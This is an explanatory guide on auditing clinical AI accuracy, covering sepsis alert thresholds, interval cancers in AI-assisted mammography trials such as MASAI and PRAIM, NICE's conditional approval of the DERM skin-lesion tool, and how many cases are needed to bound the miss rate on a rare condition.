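The hospital also has to decide how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments, where it produced alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6%. When the researchers counted sepsis at any time during the stay, the number rose to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4%. But in half of those 2,253 encounters the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the higher PPV includes more than a thousand alerts that came too late to predict it.

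Sensitivity also depends on which septic patients the denominator includes. The Houston researchers report a sensitivity of 14.7% for the six-hour window, but they exclude 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came at other times. Including all 5,433 septic patients lowers sensitivity to about 10%.

### Setting the threshold

Wong and colleagues compared the four systems by finding, at each one, the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of the septic patients.

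| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after the first-hour exclusion | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan, where the threshold is 14, but not at Emory, where it is 37. Michigan already misses 40% of cases and would miss more if it used Emory's threshold. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold, but its staff would have to handle many more alerts. Each of the four hospital systems had retrained the model on its own patients, and those patients differed, so there was little reason to expect one threshold to suit them all.

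The threshold can also vary within a hospital system. At Mass General Brigham, a statistical rule that balances sensitivity against specificity gave a threshold of 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The rule doesn't account for staffing or the harm of a missed case. With any method, the hospital should choose the threshold using patients from one period and measure accuracy on patients from a later one, because a threshold tends to look slightly better on the patients used to choose it.

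Michigan's percentages are easier to judge as counts. In 10,000 encounters with a sepsis rate of 4.1%:

- 410 patients have sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, the model catches 246 and misses 164.
- 9,590 patients do not. At 83% specificity, the model flags 17% of them, or about 1,630.

Staff would have to assess about 1,876 flagged patients to find 246 with sepsis, or seven to eight for each case. The 10,000 patients also exclude those who became septic in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this group made up 30.1% of all septic patients, so about 177 of them would have arrived alongside the 410 septic patients already counted. If they are included, the model detects 246 of 587 septic patients, or 42%.

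Whether that is useful depends on what staff do in response to an alert. It may be reasonable to do seven or eight quick bedside checks for each case of sepsis, but probably not to give seven or eight courses of antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 offered a net benefit only where a false alarm does little harm.

Version 2 still clearly improves on version 1. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every system and threshold. Wong and colleagues note that studies of some other models have generally reported higher accuracy, including studies of Sepsis Watch, which researchers have also validated at several sites. Those figures come from different hospitals and patients, so they don't establish which model a given hospital should buy. To find out, the hospital would have to run both models on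 the same patients, with the same label and cut-offs.

### Why a pooled AUROC cannot set a triage threshold

Models that rank emergency patients by urgency raise the same problem, and hospitals have even less published evidence to rely on. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed models that predict critical illness or deterioration in emergency patients and pooled four studies of adults. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, but the studies varied so much that the AUROC in a new, similar setting could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. They found only two studies of children, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.99, and did not pool them.

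Even an exact AUROC would not tell a hospital where to set the threshold. Take two invented rules that each sort patients simply into "urgent" and "not urgent". For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Rule A has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, rule B has 80% and 95%, and so both have an AUROC of 0.875. Now apply them to 10,000 emergency visits, 200 of them by critically ill patients:

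| | Critically ill patients missed | Other patients marked urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | 1,960 |
| Rule B | 40 | 490 |

A department with a short queue might prefer rule A. In a crowded one, the extra 1,470 people marked urgent would delay everyone else, possibly including the critically ill. Both rules have the same AUROC, so comparing AUROCs doesn't help a department choose between them.

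Ashour and El-Banna also projected, from assumed thresholds and rates of illness, that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. In four studies that compared AI-assisted models directly with conventional triage, the models had AUROCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher. The reviewers warn that this does not establish superiority at the thresholds hospitals would use.

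### Counting patients or counting scores

Version 2 recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days gets nearly 300 scores. A hospital can count each patient once, by asking whether any score passed the threshold before sepsis began. Or it can judge every score separately, by asking whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. At Michigan, the results look like descriptions of two different products:

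| Version 2 at Michigan | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient counted once | 0.82 | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| Each score judged on the next 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% | 96% | 2% |

Suppose the 74-year-old man becomes septic 30 hours after he arrives. His score was above the threshold for an hour on the first evening and for the last two hours before sepsis began. The model correctly flagged him if the hospital counts by patient. If it counts each score separately, the four high scores on the first evening are false alarms, because sepsis did not follow within four hours. The sensitivity for this one man is then 50%, because eight of the 16 scores in the final four hours were high.

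In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap at three Boston-area hospitals. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one when measured by patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when measured by score.

They argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is. For each patient with sepsis, they kept only the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, so earlier false alarms were not counted. For each patient without sepsis, they used the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

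The 0.62 may in turn understate the model's accuracy. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 reached 0.84 when Dutta and colleagues judged each score by what happened in the next eight hours. That hospital system had retrained the model on its own patients, while the Boston-area hospitals in Tuttle's study had not. The calculations also differed. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so each patient was compared only with others at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, but giving higher scores early on does not raise a model's accuracy under this method.

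Whether to count by patient or by score depends on what an alert does. If a high score puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting by patient is close to what staff experience. If every high score can interrupt a nurse, the hospital should count by score. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours, and the count should then apply the same muting rules as the live system. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct alerts.

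### Calibration and patient groups

Version 2's scores run from 0 to 100, so staff may misread them as percentages. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and at Mass General Brigham the PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold. A hospital can make its own conversion table by grouping past encounters by their highest score and calculating how often patients in each group developed sepsis. If sepsis developed in 12 of every 100 encounters with a peak score between 20 and 29, a doctor can treat a peak of 24 as a risk of roughly 12%.

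When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk under Sepsis-3 was 0.05, or five percentage points. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so the average gap was larger than the average risk. Few hospitals can find a comparable figure elsewhere, because most of the studies Patel and colleagues reviewed did not report calibration.

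The hospital should then repeat its measurements for separate groups of patients, and the AUROC alone is a poor way to compare them. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the model detected only 35% of septic patients under 34 at a threshold of 25, against 67% of those over 69, even though its AUROC was higher for the younger group (0.87 against 0.75). The model ranked the younger patients well against each other, but their scores rarely reached 25. It also flagged about a third of the over-69s without sepsis.

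Only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis, so the model's true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, and rarer conditions leave even fewer cases. Wong and colleagues audited version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that corresponded to the groups' sepsis rates. But they compared AUROCs and typical scores, which would not reveal a gap like the one between Tuttle's age groups. A hospital should compare sensitivity and false alarms across groups at the threshold it intends to use.

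A model's performance also depends on where in the hospital it is used. At Mass General Brigham, when each score was judged on the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all patients in intensive care are very ill, so the model has less to separate them by.

### Running the model silently

A hospital can do everything described so far with stored records. In a silent trial, it runs the model on current patients in real time but hides the output from the staff treating them. This catches faults that stored records can hide. For example, a blood sample taken at 9:00 may not produce a result until 10:30. If the records list the result under 9:00, a test on them will give the model the result an hour and a half before it was available.

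Hiding the output also keeps the model's alerts from affecting its measured accuracy. If staff see an alert, a nurse may call a doctor, who orders cultures and antibiotics as a precaution. Sepsis-3 counts those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can help get a false alarm counted as a correct prediction.

Alerts were live during the four-system study, which Wong and colleagues concede may have inflated version 2's accuracy. But they note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, and that all four systems had already been using version 1 for alerts. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. A silent trial is therefore easiest to run before a hospital starts using alerts.

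Mass General Brigham retrained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently from March 17 to August 31, 2024 without changing the model or its settings. At the threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21% of all encounters, and about 11% of those flagged had sepsis. Because the run was silent, managers could see this workload before nurses had to handle it.

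Patel and colleagues recommend a silent run as the minimum before a hospital switches such a tool on. Small hospitals will find retraining the model harder than running it silently, because Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining. An emergency department with 10,000 visits a year would need three and a half years to collect that many, and by then its patients and its way of recording data may have changed.

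A silent trial cannot show whether alerts would help patients, because nobody acts on them. It can also count some good warnings as false alarms. If a doctor suspects an infection and treats it early, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and a high score from an hour before the treatment is then counted as an error. Doctors have to read the charts of flagged patients who got early antibiotics and never met the criteria to find these cases.

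## Checking a cancer-detection model when missed cancers surface later

A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient with a sepsis alert met its criteria for sepsis. With cancer, the wait depends on the model's score. If the 56-year-old woman's mammogram gets a high score and the radiologists recall her, she has more imaging and a biopsy, and within weeks a pathologist confirms cancer or rules it out. If her score is low and she gets the all-clear, she doesn't have a biopsy, so a missed cancer stays hidden until she finds a lump or attends her next screening. Screenings are 18 months to two years apart for most women in Sweden and three years apart in the UK. By then she may have moved, and the hospital that diagnoses her may never tell the one that cleared her.

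An interval cancer is a cancer found after a clear screening examination and before the next examination is due. If a hospital stops counting cancers once the biopsy results from screening are in, it will miss all the interval cancers.

### How a sensitivity of 76% can look like 95%

Verification bias is the error that arises when only the patients a model flags get the test that would show whether it was right. In an invented screening programme, 12,500 women have mammograms and 100 have cancer. The model flags 476 women, who all have further tests. The radiologists also recall a few women the model did not flag, and find four more cancers.

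| | Cancer found at screening | Cancer found later | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76 | 0 | 400 | 476 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 20 | 12,000 | 12,024 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 12,400 | 12,500 |

Two months after screening, the hospital knows of 80 cancers, 76 of which the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 95%. Three years later, another 20 women have been diagnosed with cancers that the model had missed, and the sensitivity is 76 out of 100, or 76%. The PPV is 16% on both dates, and the specificity stays just under 97%. The early figures are therefore reliable except for sensitivity, which matters most to a woman who has been given an all-clear.

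Even the 76% depends on counting all 20 late cancers as misses, though some may have started growing after the screening or been invisible on an X-ray. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. That would be four to six of the 20. Counting all 20 is harsh on the software, but it gives a fair picture of how much cancer the screening did not find.

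In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography software on the stored images of 115,973 women from five UK screening services, then used 39 months of follow-up to see who had developed cancer.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the software flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 876 | 91.3% |
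| Before the next screening | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

At the same threshold, the same software has a sensitivity of 91% if the count includes only cancers found at the screening, about 73% if it also includes interval cancers, and 54% if it includes cancers found at the next round as well. The 91% can't be used to compare the software with radiologists, because it counts only cancers that radiologists found. On the full count, the first human reader caught 43.7%, compared with the software's 54%.

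Some of the software's early detections may have been luck. Among the women it flagged who later had an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases but the exact lesion in only 58%. A radiologist who recalled a woman and examined the wrong spot might still have missed her cancer.

Published studies differ in how long they wait for missed cancers to surface. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography software, includes six studies that reported missed cancers or sensitivity. Two counted only cancers found at screening, and the other four followed women for 12 or 24 months. A buyer should ask for the length of follow-up before comparing sensitivities.

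### Five ways to find the misses

A cancer registry collects diagnoses from a whole region or country, so it includes women diagnosed at other hospitals. The hospital sends the registry its list of cleared patients, and the registry identifies those who were later diagnosed with cancer. This takes permission and an analyst's time but no extra reading of images, so it costs little per patient. The hospital must wait for the full screening interval plus the time the registry takes to process new diagnoses. When Lång and colleagues needed early results from a Swedish trial, the registry was behind, and they had to go through the records of every recalled woman by hand.

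For a faster answer, a specialist can read a random sample of the cases the model cleared, without seeing its scores. This gives results within days, but the specialist's time is expensive and the readings find few missed cancers. In the invented programme, 12,020 women were given an all-clear and 20 of them had cancer, so 1,000 extra readings would include fewer than two of the missed cancers on average, and the specialist might miss those too. The sample has to be random because rereading only cases with borderline scores would never find the cancers that the model scored as very low risk. The next section covers how large the sample has to be.

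Rereading earlier images takes much less work, because it involves only the patients who turned out to have cancer. Radiologists search the mammogram from before the diagnosis for signs of the tumour and check what score the model gave it. This separates visible cancers from those that nobody could have seen. But it can't start until the cancers surface, and a radiologist who knows that there is a tumour will find it more easily. Mixing in images from healthy women reduces that advantage.

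A hospital can avoid the wait by running a new model on old images whose follow-up is already complete, as Kelly and colleagues did. But results on old images may not hold for current ones. The researchers had set the software's threshold using data from around 2016. When they ran it silently at two London services in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. Old images also can't show what was wrong with a woman whom only the software flagged, because nobody recalled her for a biopsy at the time.

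A randomised trial is the slowest and most expensive method. It randomly assigns patients to screening with or without the model, follows both groups and compares the cancers that surface later. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute a difference in later cancers to the model. The trial needs tens of thousands of women because interval cancers affect only one or two in a thousand. No ordinary hospital could run such a trial alone.

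### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a Swedish trial that enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women, 19 of whom they excluded from the analysis.

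A computer assigned each examination to one of two groups after the radiographer had taken the images. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker had calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fell on each level. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

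The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at after a first reading without the marks. Under the trial's instructions, they were to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | With the model | Two radiologists, no model |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
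| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings (first 80,033 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the reading workload figures come from the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues. Radiologists did 44.3% less reading with the model, a large reduction for countries that are short of breast radiologists. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the reduced reading did not lead to more false alarms.

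The higher sensitivity needs more careful interpretation. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The published percentages correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening with the model and 262 without it. So the radiologists who had the model found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers in their group.

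Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening or later, so those women got earlier treatment. Others might never have made the woman ill, and finding these is called overdiagnosis. Chance may also have put somewhat more cancers in one group. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the model had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. According to Lund University, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That fits earlier detection but doesn't rule out overdiagnosis.

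The number of interval cancers is therefore the better test, and the researchers had chosen it as the trial's main outcome from the start.

### What "non-inferior" allows a hospital to conclude

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers decided they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading work. At the control group's rate, 20% is about 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. The margin is a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable for a given reduction in work, and a hospital or a patient could reasonably choose a stricter one.

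The interval-cancer rate with the model was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The model passed because the upper end of the interval, 1.18, was below the threshold of 1.20.

The model passed narrowly. By a standard approximation, two or three more interval cancers in its group would have pushed the upper limit of the confidence interval above the allowed 1.20. But the best single estimate favours the model, and a hospital can reasonably conclude that reading scans this way is unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than a fifth.

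The hospital can't conclude that the model reduces missed cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 82 and 93 about four times in ten. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", gives the count correctly, but readers could easily mistake it for a proven effect. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

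The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with the model and 89 without it, and 38 larger or more advanced ones with the model and 48 without it. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. Both counts were lower with the model, which is encouraging, but they overlap heavily because a large invasive tumour is included in both.

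### What MASAI leaves open

Nobody yet knows whether the model saves lives. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer than interval cancers and come later, so comparing deaths with and without the model would require more women, many more years of follow-up, or both.

Hall reports that the researchers also acknowledged that they used one make of X-ray machine, one AI program and one round of screening, and had no data on race or ethnicity. Four sites in southwest Sweden screened all the women, and a single unit read all the images. Of its 16 radiologists, 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A clinic with less experienced staff would rely on a weaker single reader than the trial did.

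The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. Later versions miss different cancers, possibly fewer, and a hospital that buys one can't determine from the trial how many it misses. Repeating the trial for every version is impractical because the results would arrive years after each release.

MASAI also tested the model and the radiologists together. At least one radiologist read every examination, including those with a score of 1. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies of the same version, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. In the trial, a single radiologist had to catch cancers like the other 10–13%, which had lower scores. MASAI is therefore not evidence that a hospital can safely use the scores to skip the radiologist altogether.

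The results also depend on how radiologists respond to the score, and some may look less carefully when it is low (see the section on overrides). In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the trial's comparison with double reading and the saving it found do not apply directly.

### PRAIM: what happens when radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. PRAIM had over four times as many women as MASAI but did not randomise them. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose, for each examination, whether to open it in ordinary software or in the company Vara's AI-supported viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two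 radiologists used the AI viewer for the final report.

The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list. When a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, the viewer showed an alert, called the "safety net", and marked the suspicious region.

Some radiologists went through the examinations tagged "normal" quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because notes made in one program didn't display properly in another when colleagues met to discuss a case. Because of this switching, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

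This biased the comparison against the AI, because the control group had more of the suspicious examinations and so more cancer to find. The AI group still had a slightly higher raw detection rate, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 6.0 in the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit from conversations with users while they were still collecting data, and had to change their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated the probability that it would be read with AI, given which radiologists were on duty and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then weighted each examination by its estimated probability of being in the other group. An examination with a 90% chance of being read with AI counted 0.1 if it was in the AI group and 0.9 if it was in the control group. This gave the most weight overall to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either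 group. After this adjustment, the rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

An adjustment like this can correct only for the factors in the calculation. If radiologists also chose the viewer by how difficult an image looked, beyond what the tag captured, some bias would remain. The researchers checked by adding age, breast density and screening round to the calculation, and the increase stayed at 17.6%. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the adjusted difference should have been zero, and got 0.8%. They took this as a sign that no bias remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points could have gone undetected. PRAIM is good evidence that the AI viewer raised detection in ordinary practice, but a randomised comparison would give a more reliable estimate of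 the size of the increase. The researchers' affiliations include Vara.

More than half of that increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 with AI, while the rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI.

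PRAIM can't yet resolve this, because its published results include no interval cancers. The shortest follow-up was 200 days, which was enough time to complete the records of women with a diagnosis but not to find the women whose cancers everyone had missed. Radiologists found 2,881 cancers, of which the software had tagged 45 as normal. These figures don't show that the software's sensitivity was 98.4%, because the total leaves out the cancers that everyone missed. The hospital in the invented programme made the same mistake when it calculated 95% after two months.

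The data on the safety net have the same gap. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts in the AI group and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody knew at the time of publication how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out after two to three years. They also write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each of those examinations and might have spotted some of the cancers without help.

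### DERM: clearing patients without a specialist

In both breast studies, a radiologist looked at every image. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a skin-lesion model made by the British company Skin Analytics, can work without a specialist's check. After a GP refers a patient with a suspicious mole to the National Health Service (NHS) urgent cancer service, staff photograph the mole with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies the picture. A dermatologist reviews the case if DERM labels the mole as cancer or pre-cancer. If DERM labels it as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the picture.

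DERM is attractive because it could free up capacity on the urgent pathway. Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

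NICE's 2024 draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. The final guidance of May 2025 allows the NHS to use it for three years while the company collects evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026, and the conditional approval still stands. During the three years, NICE wants services to monitor DERM's performance regularly and to have a health professional review every case in a patient with black or brown skin. NICE may withdraw the guidance if the company does not produce the evidence, and after three years it will decide whether the NHS can use DERM routinely.

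NICE's committee had several sets of figures for DERM working on its own. Some came from DERM-003 and DERM-005, which compared it with dermatologists, and others came from a separate study of two NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals).

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-005: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| DERM-005: dermatologists working from images | 97.0% | 71.9% |
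| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM-003: dermatologists seeing the patient | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| Two NHS trusts: DERM | 96–100% | 70.1–73.4% |

The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap in both comparisons, and the committee saw no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists. But neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In DERM-005, DERM's sensitivity could plausibly have been from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study could have failed to detect a real disadvantage. The specificities vary even more. At a specificity of 45%, DERM would send more than half of harmless lesions to a dermatologist.

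The largest set of figures is the company's own, from NHS services between April 2020 and November 2023. It gives a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common types. The data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 (about a third) came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes that the company could use to calculate sensitivity. If a lesion was more likely to have a final outcome when DERM had flagged it, the 97% is too high, for the same reason as the 95% in the invented screening programme. In DERM-003, the label for lesions without a biopsy was one dermatologist's opinion, and NICE's committee was concerned that this could bias the result.

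### What happens to the patients DERM discharges

A discharged patient gets the result and advice to keep watching the mole and seek help if it changes or worries them. Without a second reader, finding a missed cancer depends on the patient noticing a change and going back to the GP. If the GP then refers them to a different hospital, the service that used DERM may never hear of it.

A hospital can pay the company £17 per case for a "second read" before patients are discharged, in which a dermatologist looks at the pictures DERM has cleared. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95% on its own, a second read could raise it to about 98%.

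Of 10,000 lesions, 600 would be cancers at the usual rate of 6%. At a specificity of 42%, the figure in the company's economic model, DERM would clear about 4,000 lesions, including 30 cancers. Second reads of all 4,000 would cost about £68,000 and catch around 18 of those 30 cancers, or roughly £3,800 for each extra cancer found.

That seems worthwhile to find a melanoma early. But second readers also reverse many correct discharges, which is a harder problem. At the two NHS trusts, they overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge. At that rate, they would send 1,600 to 2,000 of the 4,000 patients back to the dermatologists, nearly all without cancer, and DERM would free much less capacity than intended.

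NHS England recommends that a new site consider starting with second reads, in which dermatologists also review DERM's cases, and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how the system works locally. Second reads quickly show how often dermatologists disagree with DERM, but not which cancers both missed. When the site stops second reads, it can no longer measure disagreement either. A hospital could continue them for a random sample of discharged patients and use the national cancer registry to check whether the rest are later diagnosed with cancer.

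NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the registry as a possible data source and suggests two kinds of study. One compares services that use DERM with similar services that don't, and follows patients in both. The other compares a service before and after it adopts DERM. The before-and-after design is weak at finding missed cancers if it counts only the cancers that the service diagnoses. A patient whom DERM wrongly cleared would not appear in the count, and managers could mistake a small fall in diagnoses for ordinary variation. Linking discharged patients' records to the registry would fix this.

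In March 2026, NICE reclassified the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from images as useful rather than essential evidence. Evidence on DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy in black and brown skin is still essential. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that only the company must produce this evidence and that sites take part only if they agree to. NHS England recommends that trusts collect data with the company, but a hospital that wants to know about its own missed cancers should not assume that someone else is counting them.

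### Few cancers in dark skin

The evidence is most limited for patients with black or brown skin. None of the participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did. The company's more recent data on brown and black skin include no missed cancers. NICE's assessors took this as a sign that DERM works as well on brown and black skin as on white skin, but the committee said there was still little data.

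NICE reports this result without saying how many melanomas, or cancers of any kind, it is based on. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian patients. If the usual 6% of the 27,747 usable lesions were cancers, there would be about 1,700 cancers, with roughly eight in those patients. Only some of the eight would be melanomas. Even if the model found all eight, its true sensitivity could still be about 70%.

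Part of the risk also comes from suspicious lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM is not suitable for assessing and which patients from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have. Patients with these lesions normally go straight to a dermatologist, provided that the GP recognises the lesion as suspicious and refers them.

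## How many cases an audit of rare emergencies and cancers needs

Eight cancers are too few for a hospital to judge how well DERM works on dark skin, and any rare condition poses the same problem. Suppose an emergency department uses an urgency model and sees 1,000 critically ill patients in a year. Five of them have an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. The model flags 955 of the 1,000, including all five dissections. If a software update then made it miss every dissection but changed nothing else, its sensitivity would fall from 95.5% to 95.0%. Chance alone can move a figure based on 1,000 patients by more than a percentage point either way, so nobody monitoring only overall sensitivity would notice the change.

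Averages can also hide large differences between common conditions. *Generalizable cancer detection from ultra-low-pass WGS via deep contextual modeling* describes a model that uses DNA fragments in the blood to detect cancer. The model detected 58% of cancers overall, but 88% of liver and biliary cancers and 29% of head and neck cancers.

### The rule of three

Suppose the department looks back at 30 dissections and finds that the model flagged them all. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the model misses each dissection with probability p, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, an auditor treats a value of p as ruled out if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest miss rate still possible is then the solution of

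(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious adverse event with an operation, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

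| Cases without a miss | Rule of three | Exact limit | Years needed at five cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 1 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 6 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 20 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 60 |

If a model misses none of 30 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses, which would take 60 years to collect at a hospital that sees five a year.

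The calculation assumes that every case has the same chance of a miss, that one miss doesn't make another more likely, and that the hospital would have learned of any miss. The last assumption often fails. A patient sent home with a dissection may die there or go to a different hospital the next day. When a study reports a count of zero, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which advises researchers on drug side effects, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

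A model can also miss no cases at one site and several at another. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, a model that reads prostate biopsies missed none of 46 cancers at one outside site and 7 of 99 at another, using the same threshold. Missing none of 46 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. If the two sites had the same true miss rate, all seven misses would fall at the second site about one time in 16, so the difference could be due to chance. The result at the first site also depended on the threshold, since the model missed 3 of the same 46 cancers at a higher one.

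### Measuring sensitivity to within five points

Most audits find some misses, and the hospital then wants to know how precise its estimate of sensitivity is. For an expected sensitivity s and a margin of error d, the number of patients with the condition it needs is

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

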